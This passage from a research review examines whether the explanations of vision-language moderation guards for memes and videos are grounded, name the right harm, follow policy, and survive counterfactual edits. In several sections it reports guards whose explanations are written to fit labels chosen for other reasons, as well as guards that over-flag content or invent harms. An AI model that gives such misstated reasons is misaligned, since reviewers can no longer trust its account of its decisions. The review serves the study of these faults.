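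The design of U-CoT+, introduced in *Read as You See* (Pan, Quan and colleagues, 2025), suggests why the two scores differ. The method separates describing the meme from judging it. A VLM first describes the picture, then answers questions about the race, gender, disability and appearance of any people in it, and whether they are celebrities. Pan and colleagues added these questions because VLMs trained to avoid bias often write only "a person", which can hide the target of the meme. A language model then merges the answers into one description and reasons from that text, following written guidelines such as not assuming that a meme is playful.

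The guidelines can improve the label without improving the description. Each extra question about the people in the picture is another chance to state something false, and the model that does the reasoning doesn't receive the picture, so it can't correct the error. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the pattern in the table. Longer descriptions alone may also explain part of the fall in VES.

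Other methods show the same pattern less strongly. Wang and colleagues tested seven methods on four datasets with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for 28 comparisons with the plain prompt. Accuracy rose in 22 of them, and VES fell in 19 of those 22. Eleven of the 19 drops were smaller than 2.5 points, so most of these methods improved the labels but left grounding roughly unchanged.

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models do not reliably write better-grounded explanations. With the plain prompt, the 32B Qwen2.5 model had a lower VES than the 7B model on all four datasets. In the newer Qwen3 family, the 32B model scored higher than the 8B model on all four, by 2.2 to 4.1 points. Size may help somewhat in newer models, although a sizeable share of claims was rejected even for the best of them.

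These averages combine correctly labelled and mislabelled memes, but the published figures still give a lower bound on the share of claims that fail when the label is correct. Thyme, a method that trains a guard to crop and enlarge parts of an image by running code, labelled 78.9% of Harm-C memes correctly with a VES of 71.4, so on average 28.6% of the claims in an explanation failed. Even if every claim about every mislabelled meme had failed, those memes would account for only 21.1 of the 28.6 points. The remaining 7.5 points must come from correctly labelled memes, so at least 9.5% of the claims in their explanations failed on average (7.5 / 78.9). The real share is probably well above that, because explanations of mislabelled memes also contain true statements.

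### Misread objects and closer looks

Wang and colleagues sorted the atomic facts into three groups: visual facts, attributes and relations. Attributes and relations failed more often than visual facts, which mostly concern the objects present. Wang and colleagues see this as especially serious because attributes and relations often determine what a meme means. That is convincing for relations, since it can matter a great deal who in a picture is threatening whom. It is less convincing for attributes. According to the appendix, that group contains only colours and counts, and the colour of a hat or the number of panels seldom decides whether a meme is harmful. (The main text places counts among the visual facts instead.)

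Five of the eight methods let a guard inspect parts of the image more closely, but none of the five consistently improved grounding. To find out why, Wang and colleagues measured how often guards used the tools in one of these methods, DyFo. The rate ranged from 1.6% of MAMI memes for Qwen3.5-27B to 66.1% of PrideMM memes for Qwen3-32B-VL. They also counted how often a guard zoomed in on an area covering less than 85% of the image, a generous definition of a focused look. No VLM did this on more than 40.5% of a dataset's memes.

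Wang and colleagues' figures give little support to their suggestion that guards describe memes badly partly because they use tools too rarely and too loosely. If this were true, the VLMs that used tools most should have gained most from DyFo. But on MAMI, Qwen3-32B-VL used tools on 65.4% of memes and its VES fell by 4.7 points compared with the plain prompt, while Qwen3.5-27B used them on 1.6% and its VES barely changed. Since the two VLMs differ in other ways, a fairer test would compare explanations of the same meme with and without tools. Wang and colleagues' training method, TCG-RL, relies on such a comparison.

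Zooming in doesn't help if the guard then misidentifies what it sees. One Harm-C meme shows a man holding a bottle of bleach, with captions saying that it is time for your medicine and that the medicine reportedly kills the virus. Thyme zoomed in on the captions and the product, mistook the bleach for cough drops, and labelled the meme harmless, calling it a benign political joke. Here both the description and the label were wrong, but they were consistent with each other, since a meme recommending cough drops would not be dangerous. The explanation may therefore faithfully reflect Thyme's reasoning, even though that reasoning relied on a misreading.

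In another Harm-C meme, Thyme made a similar mistake but still chose the right label. The captions include a joke that you can't die of COVID if you kill yourself and a question about whether a product is a vaccine. Thyme's explanation misidentified a spray bottle as hand sanitizer and described the meme as harmful because it implied that hand sanitizer was a vaccine. Wang and colleagues attribute the harm to the joke about suicide, which the explanation quoted but did not give as the reason. The explanation had a VES of 0.867, the score that 13 supported facts out of 15 would give. An explanation can therefore score well on grounding even when its stated reason depends on a misidentified object and omits the main harm.

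### Right label, wrong harm

Wang and colleagues' second measure, the Safety Attribution Score (SAS), tests whether an explanation identifies the right harm. It combines three kinds of failure. The main text defines over-flagging as labelling a harmless meme harmful and naming a harm, and under-flagging as labelling a harmful meme harmless and naming none. Mis-attribution, as before, is a correct "harmful" label with the wrong harm. If OF, UF and MA are the rates of these failures, then

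SAS = 1 − (OF + UF + MA) / 3

The published tables report each failure rate as a score out of 100, where higher is better, so the SAS is the average of these three scores. With the plain prompt on Harm-C, Qwen3-8B-VL scores 89.6 for over-flagging, 98.7 for under-flagging and 85.7 for mis-attribution. Its SAS is (89.6 + 98.7 + 85.7) / 3 = 91.3.

Only the mis-attribution score concerns harmful memes with correct labels, and it can be low even when the average is high. On PrideMM, the same VLM has an SAS of 77.2 but a mis-attribution score of 54.9, so nearly half of its explanations for correctly flagged memes did not match the reference. The next table gives the mis-attribution scores with the plain prompt for the three VLMs for which Wang and colleagues report them separately.

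| VLM | Harm-C | Harm-P | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-VL | 85.7 | 72.9 | 83.9 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-32B-VL | 78.4 | 80.4 | 91.5 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 79.5 | 64.4 | 81.7 | 59.1 |

A language model did the scoring here too. It read the explanation without the meme and chose one category from a list, and Wang and colleagues compared that category with the reference. They don't report checking the model's choices against those of human readers.

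The low PrideMM scores probably overstate the problem, because a meme's stance on the Pride movement is only a rough stand-in for the reason it is hateful. If a hateful meme supports the movement and attacks one of its critics, an explanation that correctly names the critic as the target could still fail, because the judge has to convert it into "support", "oppose" or "neutral". The published prompt also asks the judge whom the meme targets, even when the listed categories are stances. A more direct reference was available, because Shah and colleagues had annotated the target of every hateful meme, with slightly higher agreement than for stance (0.81 against 0.75).

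The test is too lenient on Harm-C and Harm-P because the reference gives only the type of target. An explanation could say that a meme about Donald Trump attacks Joe Biden and still pass, since both are individuals. In the Harm-P test set, 96 of the 170 memes with a recorded target are aimed at individuals, so a guard that always said the target was an individual would score about 56, compared with 64.4 for Qwen3.5-27B.

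The 500 misogynous memes in MAMI's test set carry 997 type annotations, about two each, but the judge picks only one type per explanation. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they compared one type with several. If matching any of a meme's types counts, a guard that gave stereotyping as the reason every time would score 70.

The mis-attribution scores therefore suggest that the problem is common. The evidence is clearest on Harm-C and Harm-P, where annotators agreed about the target and naming the wrong type is a substantial mistake. On those two datasets, 14% to 36% of the explanations for correctly flagged memes named the wrong type of target or none. These percentages come from small samples. Harm-C's test set has only 124 harmful memes, and the score covers only those that the guard flagged.

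### Two descriptions of the attribution test

Wang and colleagues define the other two parts of the SAS differently in the main text and the appendix, which changes what the scores mean. Under the main text's definitions, almost every wrong label should count as a failure, because a guard that labels a harmless meme harmful will nearly always name some harm. The prompts in the appendix require much more before the judge reports a failure. The judge should report over-flagging only if no reasonable reader could accept the harmful interpretation. It should report under-flagging only if the explanation itself mentions clearly harmful content and then explains it away, so an explanation that overlooks the harm altogether does not count.

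The published numbers fit the definitions in the appendix but not those in the main text. On Harm-C, Qwen3-8B-VL labelled 65.0% of the 354 memes correctly and got 124 wrong. If the failure rates applied to all harmless and all harmful memes, an over-flagging rate of 10.4% on 230 harmless memes would give about 24 failures, and an under-flagging rate of 1.3% on 124 harmful memes would give about 2. That would leave almost 100 wrong labels unaccounted for. If the rates applied only to wrong labels, the main text's definitions would make them close to 100%. The under-flagging score of 98.7 therefore shows that the guard seldom explained away a harm it had mentioned, but it does not measure how often the guard missed one.

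This undermines Wang and colleagues' conclusion that guards are more prone to inventing harm than to overlooking it. They base that conclusion on lower scores for over-flagging than for under-flagging, but the under-flagging test excludes overlooked harm. The pattern also reverses on MAMI with the plain prompt, where all three VLMs in the table above scored lower on under-flagging than on over-flagging.

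The main text and the appendix also differ on which explanations the judge read. The main text limits the test to explanations without visual errors, so that a misread picture cannot be the reason an explanation names the wrong harm. In the appendix, the judge is told to assume that every stated visual fact is true, which would allow explanations that misdescribe the picture. The rubbish-bag explanation of the skunk meme would then pass, because a caption about smell next to a split rubbish bag does mock the reader. The main text's limit would exclude it, along with many others, given how often visual claims failed.

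SAS scores may still be worth comparing with each other, because the same procedure produced all of them. They show that attribution can improve while grounding gets worse. U-CoT+ raised the SAS of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Harm-C from 80.7 to 84.8, but its VES fell by more than nine points, so its explanations named the harm better but described the picture less well. Larger VLMs also did better on attribution. With the plain prompt, the 32B model in both the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families had a higher SAS than its smaller relative on all four datasets, by as much as 13.5 points on MAMI. Thyme raised accuracy by 6.9 to 14.4 points across the datasets but lowered SAS on all of them.

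### Larger models

Wang and colleagues tested no model above 32 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for the strongest current VLMs. In *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?*, Xing, Chai and colleagues (2026) offer some related evidence on two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini-3, though both have newer successors. They collected 2,455 memes from X, 4chan and Weibo and sorted the hateful ones into eight categories, including race, religion and health status. AI models proposed the annotations and people checked them.

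When shown only the meme, GPT-4o correctly judged whether it was hateful 86.3% of the time, but it chose exactly the right set of categories only 26.3% of the time. For Gemini-3, the figures were 67.0% and 33.2%. Exact matching is strict because one extra category makes the whole answer wrong. GPT-4o tended to name too many. Averaged over the categories, it found 79.9% of the correct ones, but only 50.6% of its choices were right. Adding the text of the post in which the meme appeared made exact matches rarer, at 19.9% for GPT-4o.

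Xing and colleagues asked for the categories directly rather than extracting them from an explanation. A model might name the harm well in its own words and still choose badly from a fixed list. Even so, the results show that a model can be good at recognizing hateful memes and much worse at identifying the kind of hate.

They also had the models write a short reason for each hateful meme, such as "mock a religious group", and compared it with a reference using BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. LLaVA-1.6-7B, which labelled every meme hateful, scored 97.4, and GPT-4o scored 97.5. These scores are too close to show which model gives better reasons. Wang and colleagues' comparison of categories is more informative, despite its faults.

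### What a wrong explanation shows about the decision

Chowdhury and colleagues use flawed explanations as evidence of flawed decisions. They tested four older models (LLaVA-7B, Qwen2-7B, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku) on 500 memes, half of them hateful. None detected hate well. The best, GPT-4o mini with three worked examples in its prompt, caught 57% of the hateful memes.

Chowdhury and colleagues give a second example, besides LLaVA-7B's invented phrase, of a correct label with a bad justification. GPT-4o mini labelled a racist meme about Black children as hateful. Its justification attributed the hate to the opening words of the joke, which follow a common and neutral meme format, and omitted the line about a shooting range that made the meme hateful. Chowdhury and colleagues write that the models often reached the right answer through flawed logic, but they give no rate, and their systematic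 review covered the memes that the models had misclassified. The two examples show that these models sometimes give bad justifications for correct labels, but not how often.

LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku both wrongly flagged a harmless meme containing the word "Jewish", and both gave an attack on a religious or ethnic group as the reason. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the word alone almost entirely determined the decision. They may well be right, but this conclusion, like their reading of the invented phrase, depends on the justifications being faithful.

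Labels alone can be evidence that a system relies on keywords. In the MAMI competition, Fersini and colleagues found 109 harmless memes that at least three quarters of the 65 teams' systems had labelled misogynous. Of these, 38% contained words or phrases common in misogynous memes, such as "kitchen", "dishwasher" and "make me a sandwich". Seven of the 109 used a familiar misogynous phrase or scene and then reversed its message. A system that reacts to the word "kitchen" will label many misogynous memes correctly for a poor reason, and it will mislabel memes that use the word to make the opposite point.

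## Whether the label follows from the explanation and the policy

A guard's label is supposed to apply a policy, so an explanation has to show which rule a post breaks, even if it describes the post accurately and names the right harm. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a chain from policy to explanation to label, and either step can fail. The explanation can misapply the policy, such as by citing a rule that doesn't cover the content or overlooking an exception. Or the explanation can apply the policy correctly, but the guard then outputs a label that contradicts the explanation.

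### Scoring the two links

ConsisGuard is a text-only guard from Alibaba Group and two Chinese universities, whose researchers trained it on explanations that they had filtered for consistency. To measure consistency, they used a model judge, which is a language model that scores explanations in place of people. The judge gives two scores, each out of 10:

S_pg = J_pg(c, x, r)

S_de = J_de(r, y)

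Here c is the policy, and x, r and y are the input, explanation and label as before. S_pg is the score for policy grounding. It is high if the explanation identifies the relevant risk, cites or paraphrases the matching rule, and connects that rule to the content. (Grounding in this sense concerns the rules, not whether claims about a picture are true.) S_de is the score for decision entailment, which is high if the label follows from the explanation. A weighted sum combines them:

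S_pec = λ × S_pg + (1 − λ) × S_de

Wang, Chu and colleagues don't give the value of λ, but whatever it is, the sum doesn't show which link failed. With λ at 0.5, an explanation that applies the policy perfectly (10) but contradicts its label (2) gets a 6, and so does one that badly misapplies the policy (2) but leads straight to its label (10). An engineer would need to fix different things in each case.

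A low entailment score can reflect either of two mismatches. In under-enforcement, the explanation describes a harm but the guard labels the content safe, so harmful content may get through. In over-enforcement, the explanation gives reasons the content is acceptable but the guard labels it unsafe, so it may block something harmless. For example, the invented explanation of the skunk meme ended "Teasing this mild would distress nobody", but the label was "harmful". A guard given ordinary fine-tuning on explanations had both kinds of mismatch, and ConsisGuard had fewer of each.

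The entailment score partly measures plausibility, because the judge's instructions also penalize faults in the reasoning itself, not only in the step from the reasoning to the label. An explanation gets 10 points if the label follows from it completely and 1 to 3 points if it points the opposite way. But the judge is also told to deduct three points if the explanation calls content harmful because of a single neutral word, and to take off points for overlooking irony. If the guard that labels every skunk "harmful" honestly gave the skunk as its reason, the label would follow, but the judge should still deduct points, so a made-up reason about mockery would score higher.

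Wang, Chu and colleagues grouped outputs by consistency score and found that the less consistent groups had lower F1. They take this as a sign that unreliable use of the policy is associated with worse moderation. The judge's instructions may explain some of the link, since outputs that lose points for misreading context will often have wrong labels. Difficult content could also lower both scores. Their comparison of partly trained 3B guards shows the opposite pattern. One version scored 8.53 for consistency on user prompts with an F1 of 74.09, while another scored 8.20 with an F1 of 80.59.

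### A case with an exception

It is hard to judge whether an explanation applies a policy correctly if the policy is one long paragraph. In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) broke policies into parts that a program can check. They started from 186 public policy statements by platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok, on nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic injury. Filtering and merging left 24 statements, which experts split into 93 rules. Some rules concern what a post contains, others the setting in which people see it, and others its purpose.

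The experts also recorded 92 relations between rules. In an override, one rule cancels another's usual effect, as an exception does. In gating, one rule must be met before another applies, and in a threshold shift, one rule makes another stricter or more lenient. Two rules are independent if neither affects the other. Lu and colleagues then assembled 2,166 image-text cases and set four tasks, which cover the steps a moderator would take.

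This invented case has the same form as theirs. A post shows a photograph of a deep chainsaw wound, captioned "half a second is all it takes". The policy prohibits graphic images of injuries, except in content shared to promote public safety.

| Task | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Which rules does the post meet? | The ban on graphic injuries. Nothing in the post states its purpose, so it doesn't meet the exception. |
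| Relations | How do the two rules interact? | The exception overrides the ban. |
| Decidability | Is there enough information to decide? | No. A public-safety purpose would change the outcome. |
| Outcome | What follows once the purpose is known? | Allowed if the purpose is public safety, prohibited if there is no such purpose. |

Of the 31 overrides in the benchmark, 30 have this pattern, in which a purpose cancels a restriction on content.

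Suppose a guard writes, "The photograph shows a graphic injury, which the policy prohibits," and labels the post harmful. The label follows from the explanation, so a test that checks only entailment would pass it. The mistake is in the explanation, which skips the policy's exception and treats an undecided case as settled.

Suppose the post comes with a note saying it is from a forestry safety course. The guard writes, "The wound is graphic, but this is safety training," and labels the post harmless. Both the label and the reason are correct. But ConsisGuard's judge has instructions to treat an explanation that detects high-risk words as contradicting the label "unharmful", so it might count this as under-enforcement. The same problem arises when LlavaGuard's operator has declared the weapons category non-violating, because an explanation may then correctly describe a weapon and conclude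 that the policy allows the image. Recognizing a harm and labelling the content safe is a contradiction only if no exception applies. A judge that scores entailment from the explanation and label alone cannot account for an exception unless the explanation cites it.

### How well models follow the rules

Lu and colleagues tested ten VLMs: three commercial models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, all of which now have successors), five open models and two safety guards. Most scores are Macro-F1, which averages the F1 for each possible answer, so rare answers count as much as common ones. Two human experts did the same tasks on a sample of 450 cases.

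| Task | Best model | Best score | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Relations | Gemini 3.1 | 64.8 | 86.7 |
| Decidability | Qwen3-VL-4B | 64.5 | 88.9 |
| Outcome, each context separately | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.1 | 91.5 |
| Outcome, all contexts of a case correct | Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.4 | 84.2 |

Lu and colleagues call the relations between rules the clearest bottleneck in moderation by VLMs. However, for this task the model receives only the policy text and the list of rules, without an image or post. The score therefore measures how well a model can analyse a written policy, not whether it would apply the exception to the chainsaw photograph. It is also based on only 24 policy statements.

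The prompt for this task probably lowers the scores too. It defines a relation as "how one atomic rule affects the application of another", but then lists "independent", where neither rule affects the other, as a type of relation. A model that applied the definition literally would leave out independent pairs. Four of the five open models and both guards scored zero on independent relations, and no model scored above 52.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.9 on overrides, which matter most for exceptions, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 71.7.

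A similar problem affects the task of identifying rules. The prompt defines a rule as activated if the post "is relevant to the conditions" in that rule, but the experts marked a rule as activated only if the post gave direct evidence for it. In the chainsaw case, the post is relevant to the safety exception but doesn't meet it. A model that listed the exception would be following its instructions but would lose points.

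The decidability results are harder to dismiss. The test had equal numbers of decidable and undecidable cases, so random guessing would score about 50. Gemini 3.1 scored 38.6 because it treated nearly everything as decidable. It recognized at least 90% of the decidable cases in each policy area but at most 13.2% of the undecidable ones. A guard model that does this will write confident explanations for posts that the policy leaves open. Giving the models the list of rules and their relations changed their scores by between −3.8 and +5.5 points, so most of the difficulty remained.

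The last task comes closest to testing whether a model can apply exceptions. The model is given the post, the policy, and a stated audience and purpose, and decides whether the post complies. When the stated purpose was public safety, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was right 51.8% of the time, though there were only two possible answers. InternVL3.5-8B was right 6.8% of the time. It prohibited almost everything, so it got 99.5% of the non-compliant cases right but only 22.4% of the compliant ones, and it would score very well on a test made up mostly of violations.

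The two safety guards did worst on relations. LlavaGuard scored 4.7 and GuardReasoner-VL 6.6, although LlavaGuard had the highest score of any model (83.7) for recognizing rules about content. It scored 35.9 on rules about purpose. Lu and colleagues suggest that safety training can improve the recognition of harmful content without teaching a model how rules relate to each other. The low scores may also reflect the guards' training to produce verdicts in a fixed format, which is very different from naming types of relation. On two of the tasks, GuardReasoner-VL's outputs could not be converted into the required answers.

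These results concern skills that a good explanation needs. They don't show how often a guard's explanations misapply a policy, because Lu and colleagues scored only the answers, not the short reasons that most of their prompts also requested. Lu and colleagues also posed each task in a separate prompt, so a model might list one set of rules in the first task and rely on another when it decides the outcome.

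### Explaining harmful videos

A guard has to get more steps right to connect the evidence to the policy when the content is video. *HarmVideoBench* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) separates three of them, which are first recognizing what the video shows, then working out what it means, and finally bringing in outside knowledge. For example, a gesture may be easy to see but hateful only within one community. The benchmark has 1,379 harmful videos, mostly in English or Chinese, with one multiple-choice question per step for each video, or 4,137 questions in total.

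| | What the video shows | What it means | Outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 84.6 | 65.8 |
| Human annotators | 98.9 | 97.5 | 96.2 |
| Random choice | 24.9 | 24.9 | 25.1 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of 19 general-purpose models, and all of them did worse at each successive level. The human scores may be somewhat inflated because the annotators already knew the benchmark's policy, but the 30-point gap on outside knowledge is too large for this to explain much of it.

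Wu and colleagues also trained two versions of an 8B Qwen model for the benchmark and sorted 200 of their errors by cause. In the simpler version, 31.5% of the errors came from leaving out necessary context. Another 28.0% were "unsupported harm leaps", in which the model inferred a broad claim of harm from something visible without enough evidence. In the better version, these shares fell to 22.0% and 19.5%, but the share of generic moralizing and other errors rose from 10.0% to 33.0%.

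An unsupported leap in an explanation breaks its link to the policy but doesn't change the label. If an explanation exaggerates a humiliating prank into incitement to violence, the label "harmful" still follows from it. That label is always right on this benchmark because every video is harmful, so the results can't show whether the same leaps would cause a guard to flag a harmless video.

Choosing an explanation from four options is also different from writing one. Wu and colleagues describe a way to score free-text answers that rejects any answer claiming a substantially more severe harm than the reference does. They use this method only as a supplement and rank the models on multiple choice alone, because models used as judges are sensitive to style.

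### Correct parts and a wrong whole

A model can explain each part of a post correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about the whole. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, examined this with 8,187 image-text pairs. People rated the image, the text and the combination separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline content touches on a harmful subject without promoting harm. In one example, a picture of a rooftop comes with the words "I've always wondered what falling feels like". Each part is safe, but together they suggest self-harm.

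The models were about 90% accurate when the image, the text and the combination were all unsafe. When a safe image and safe text combined into something unsafe, accuracy fell to between 20% and 55%, depending on the model. The exact range is uncertain because this pattern is rare in the dataset. Palaskar and colleagues list 126 comparisons between annotators for this pattern, or about 42 image-text pairs with three annotators each.

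Palaskar and colleagues also asked models to classify the image alone and the text alone. In 34% of the errors on combinations, the model had classified both parts correctly. They conclude that models cannot reason about the combination. Some of these errors are probably less serious, because the 34% covers all kinds of combination, including those where the dispute is whether something is safe or borderline, and pairs of annotators agreed only about 60% of the time on several borderline patterns. The share also depends on the model. GPT-4o got both parts wrong in 41% of its errors.

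Even so, the finding matters to anyone who checks explanations piece by piece. A guard could write of the skunk meme, "The picture shows a skunk. The caption compliments the reader on how they smell. Neither is harmful, so the meme is harmless." The description is accurate, and the label matches the conclusion. Someone who checked each fact against the image would find no errors, and a model judge might well accept the inference that the meme is harmless because its picture and caption are each harmless.

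Making a model write out every step does not reliably improve its labels. Palaskar and colleagues tried a prompt that required the model to analyze the image, analyze the text, assess the two together, apply the policy and then give a label. GPT-4o's F1 rose from 45.8 to 54.4, but Gemini 2.5's fell from 65.3 to 64.3. They scored only the final labels, so the results don't show whether the remaining errors came from wrong steps or from labels that didn't follow from the steps.

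### What a contradiction shows and agreement does not

High consistency is fairly easy to obtain. Wang, Chu and colleagues found that ConsisGuard was less consistent than the same 7B model trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that teaches a model to favour the better of two outputs.

| 7B model | Consistency, user prompts | Consistency, AI replies | F1, user prompts | F1, AI replies |
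|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.39 | 8.50 | 69.94 | 68.05 |
| DPO | 9.65 | 9.71 | 80.69 | 80.88 |
| ConsisGuard | 9.36 | 9.42 | 81.58 | 81.65 |

The lead of 0.29 on user prompts is small compared with the noise in the scores, since the same paper reports the untrained model's consistency on user prompts as 8.39 in one place and 8.02 in another, with an identical F1. Wang, Chu and colleagues also acknowledge that the judge may be biased, and they call for wider checks by people.

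They argue that DPO improves only "surface-level consistency", and that ConsisGuard also strengthens the internal connection between writing the explanation and choosing the label. Their evidence is a measure of activity in selected parts of the model. They trained ConsisGuard to do well on that measure, so its better result is expected. But whichever guard is better, they are right that a model can learn to write explanations that match its labels while choosing the labels in some other way.

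Guards such as LlavaGuard and OmniGuard give the label before the explanation. Such a guard can write every explanation to fit its label and still get a perfect score on a test of whether the label follows from the explanation and the policy.

A contradiction between an explanation and its label is more informative than agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that 99% of faithful explanations agree with their labels and 95% of unfaithful ones do. Agreement then multiplies the odds that an explanation is faithful by only 1.04 (0.99 / 0.95). A contradiction multiplies the odds that it is unfaithful by five (0.05 / 0.01). An automatic check for contradictions is therefore a reasonable way to choose which decisions a person should review, if it accounts for the policy's exceptions.

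If a guard describes a threat and then labels the post safe, the reviewer has to read the post to tell whether the explanation or the label is wrong. The threat may be real and the label wrong, or the label may be correct and the guard may have introduced a threat that isn't in the post when it wrote the explanation.

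## Testing stated reasons by changing the image or text

If an explanation gives the real reason for a label, changing the feature it cites should usually change the label. Researchers can use this to test an explanation without looking inside the model. In a counterfactual test, they list the features of the post that a guard model's explanation cites and work out what label the explanation implies the post would get if one of them were different. Then they edit only that feature and run the guard again. If the new label or explanation doesn't fit what the first explanation implied, the first explanation probably misstated the guard's reasons.

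### The test on the skunk meme

Suppose a guard labels the skunk meme "harmful" and explains that the picture shows a foul-smelling animal and the caption is a mock compliment. The explanation relies on both details, so it implies that changing either would make the meme harmless. The two benign confounders from Kiela and colleagues make these changes separately. One replaces the skunk with roses, and the other replaces the caption with "skunks have a very particular smell".

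| Label with roses | Label with the new caption | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | The label depends on the picture and the caption, as the explanation implies. |
| Harmless | Harmful | The label depends on the picture but not on the mock compliment. The guard that labels every skunk "harmful" gives this result. |
| Harmful | Harmless | The label depends on the caption but not on the skunk. A guard that flags any remark about how the reader smells gives this result. |
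| Harmful | Harmful | The label depends on neither feature alone. The guard may flag almost everything, or it may have a reason that it left out. |

Only the new caption shows that the explanation from the guard that reacts to skunks is unfaithful. A researcher who changed just the picture would wrongly conclude that the explanation was faithful.

Suppose the guard still outputs "harmful" after the caption changes. If its second explanation is still that the caption gives a false compliment, it is describing the old caption. If the explanation is now that the caption compares people to animals, the reason has changed but the label hasn't, which suggests that the guard writes its explanations to fit its labels.

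The test checks whether the label matches the explanation, not whether the label is correct. If the skunk-hating guard had accurately given the skunk as its only reason, its explanation would imply that the meme with the new caption is also harmful. The guard would wrongly label that meme harmful, but its explanation would pass because it matches the label.

Passing both tests does not prove that an explanation is faithful. A guard that flags any skunk next to the word "you" would also pass, because the roses remove the skunk and the new caption has no "you". Detecting this would take a third caption that is harmless but contains "you", such as "love the way you photograph skunks".

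### Automating the edits

Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, automated this procedure for questions about photographs. They asked a vision-language model (VLM) a question, then asked it to explain its answer. A language model identified the visual feature that the explanation presented as decisive and wrote an instruction to change it. An image-editing model made the change by inpainting (redrawing part of the picture). The VLM then answered the same question about the edited picture and explained its new answer.

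A model judge gave each test two scores, each 0 or 1. The Prediction Change Score (PCS) is 1 if the new answer fits the edit. The second score, NCC, is 1 if the new explanation reflects the edit, for instance by no longer citing an object that the editor removed. The Counterfactual Consistency Score (CCS) averages their product over the k features tested:

CCS = (PCS₁ × NCC₁ + … + PCSₖ × NCCₖ) / k

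A test counts as a success only if both the answer and the explanation fit the edit. Ding and colleagues ran 120 tests with pictures and questions from OK-VQA, a dataset whose questions require outside knowledge.

| VLM | PCS | NCC | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0.599 | 0.503 | 0.435 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.605 | 0.622 | 0.504 |
| InternVL3-14B | 0.604 | 0.652 | 0.556 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL-7B | 0.658 | 0.626 | 0.559 |
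| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.712 | 0.743 | 0.674 |

Even the best model failed about a third of the tests, but not every failure means that the first explanation was unfaithful. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answer failed in 28.8% of tests, and both its answer and its explanation failed in 21.9% (1 − PCS − NCC + CCS). So when its answer failed, its new explanation also ignored the edit about three quarters of the time. For the other models, this happened in 70% to 83% of the tests where the answer failed. The same pattern would appear if the model had not noticed the edit or the editor had not carried it out. The judge read only the editing instruction and the VLM's outputs, so it could not tell whether the picture had changed.

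*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, describes a VLM that identified a racket by its strings. The editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, but the VLM gave the same answer and still cited strings. It may have inferred the strings from the racket's outline and based its answer on them. If so, its explanation was false about the edited picture but faithful to its reasoning, like the rubbish-bag explanation of the skunk meme. The CCS therefore partly measures grounding.

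The score also depends on the judge. When Ding and colleagues used Qwen3-235B instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro to pick the features and judge the results, the CCS of Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.674 to 0.555, a drop as large as its lead over the second-best VLM. They reported this comparison only for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so its lead may partly reflect having a judge from its own family.

The 2026 paper made the test fairer to models and stricter about which edits count. Software now marks the region that an edit should affect, and the edit counts only if it changes more than 10% of the pixels inside that region and fewer than 30% of the pixels outside it. The judge also accepts an unchanged answer if enough evidence for it remains. For example, a VLM that recognizes a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen can still call it a car after an edit removes the headlights, as long as it stops citing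 them.

The six VLMs in the 2026 paper had CCS values from 0.44 to 0.60 on 300 pictures and questions about everyday scenes, driving and spatial relations. Two people checked a sample of the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They agreed on 88 of the 100 tests that both could score, and the automatic score matched their shared verdict on 83 of those 88, so judging errors alone can't explain the low scores. But Ding and colleagues define sufficient evidence by what the edited picture supports, not by what the VLM used. They also treat a pass only as a failure to find an inconsistency.

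### Taking away the image or the text

Removing a whole image or text avoids the difficulty of editing a picture cleanly. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, used this method on ten VLMs, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They gave each VLM one of two inputs, such as a film's poster without its plot summary, and asked for its answer, the answer it would give with both inputs, and whether the input it had was sufficient. Then they supplied both inputs and compared the results. The table gives medians over the models and both choices of missing input.

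| Task | Two inputs | Model predicted a change | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | Plot summary and poster | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Maximum flow through a network | The same network as text and as a picture | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Driving questions | Two sets of three camera views | 1.8% | 28.7% |
| Whether a function is odd, even or neither | The same function as text and as a picture | 0.0% | 7.4% |

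The film result is less bad than it looks. A model given only the poster doesn't have the plot summary, so its best prediction of its later answer may be its current one, even if that answer is likely to change. Predicting the same genres doesn't imply that the summary would make no difference. The scoring was also strict, because adding or dropping one genre counted as a change, although the median was still 62.9% under a looser rule.

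The question about sufficiency is fairer, since a model can recognize, without knowing the plot, that a poster may not be enough to determine a film's genres. When models reported that the input was insufficient, they were usually right, in that supplying the missing input changed the answer in a median of 77.6% of film cases. But the median model gave this warning in only 13.9% of the cases in which its answer later changed.

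Javadov and colleagues also gave the models both inputs and asked what answer each input would have supported alone. This avoids the guessing problem because nothing is hidden. For films, the models' claims implied that in 14.3% of cases, neither input alone would have produced the final answer. When Javadov and colleagues ran the inputs separately, the figure was 38.0%, so the models understated how often their answers depended on the combination.

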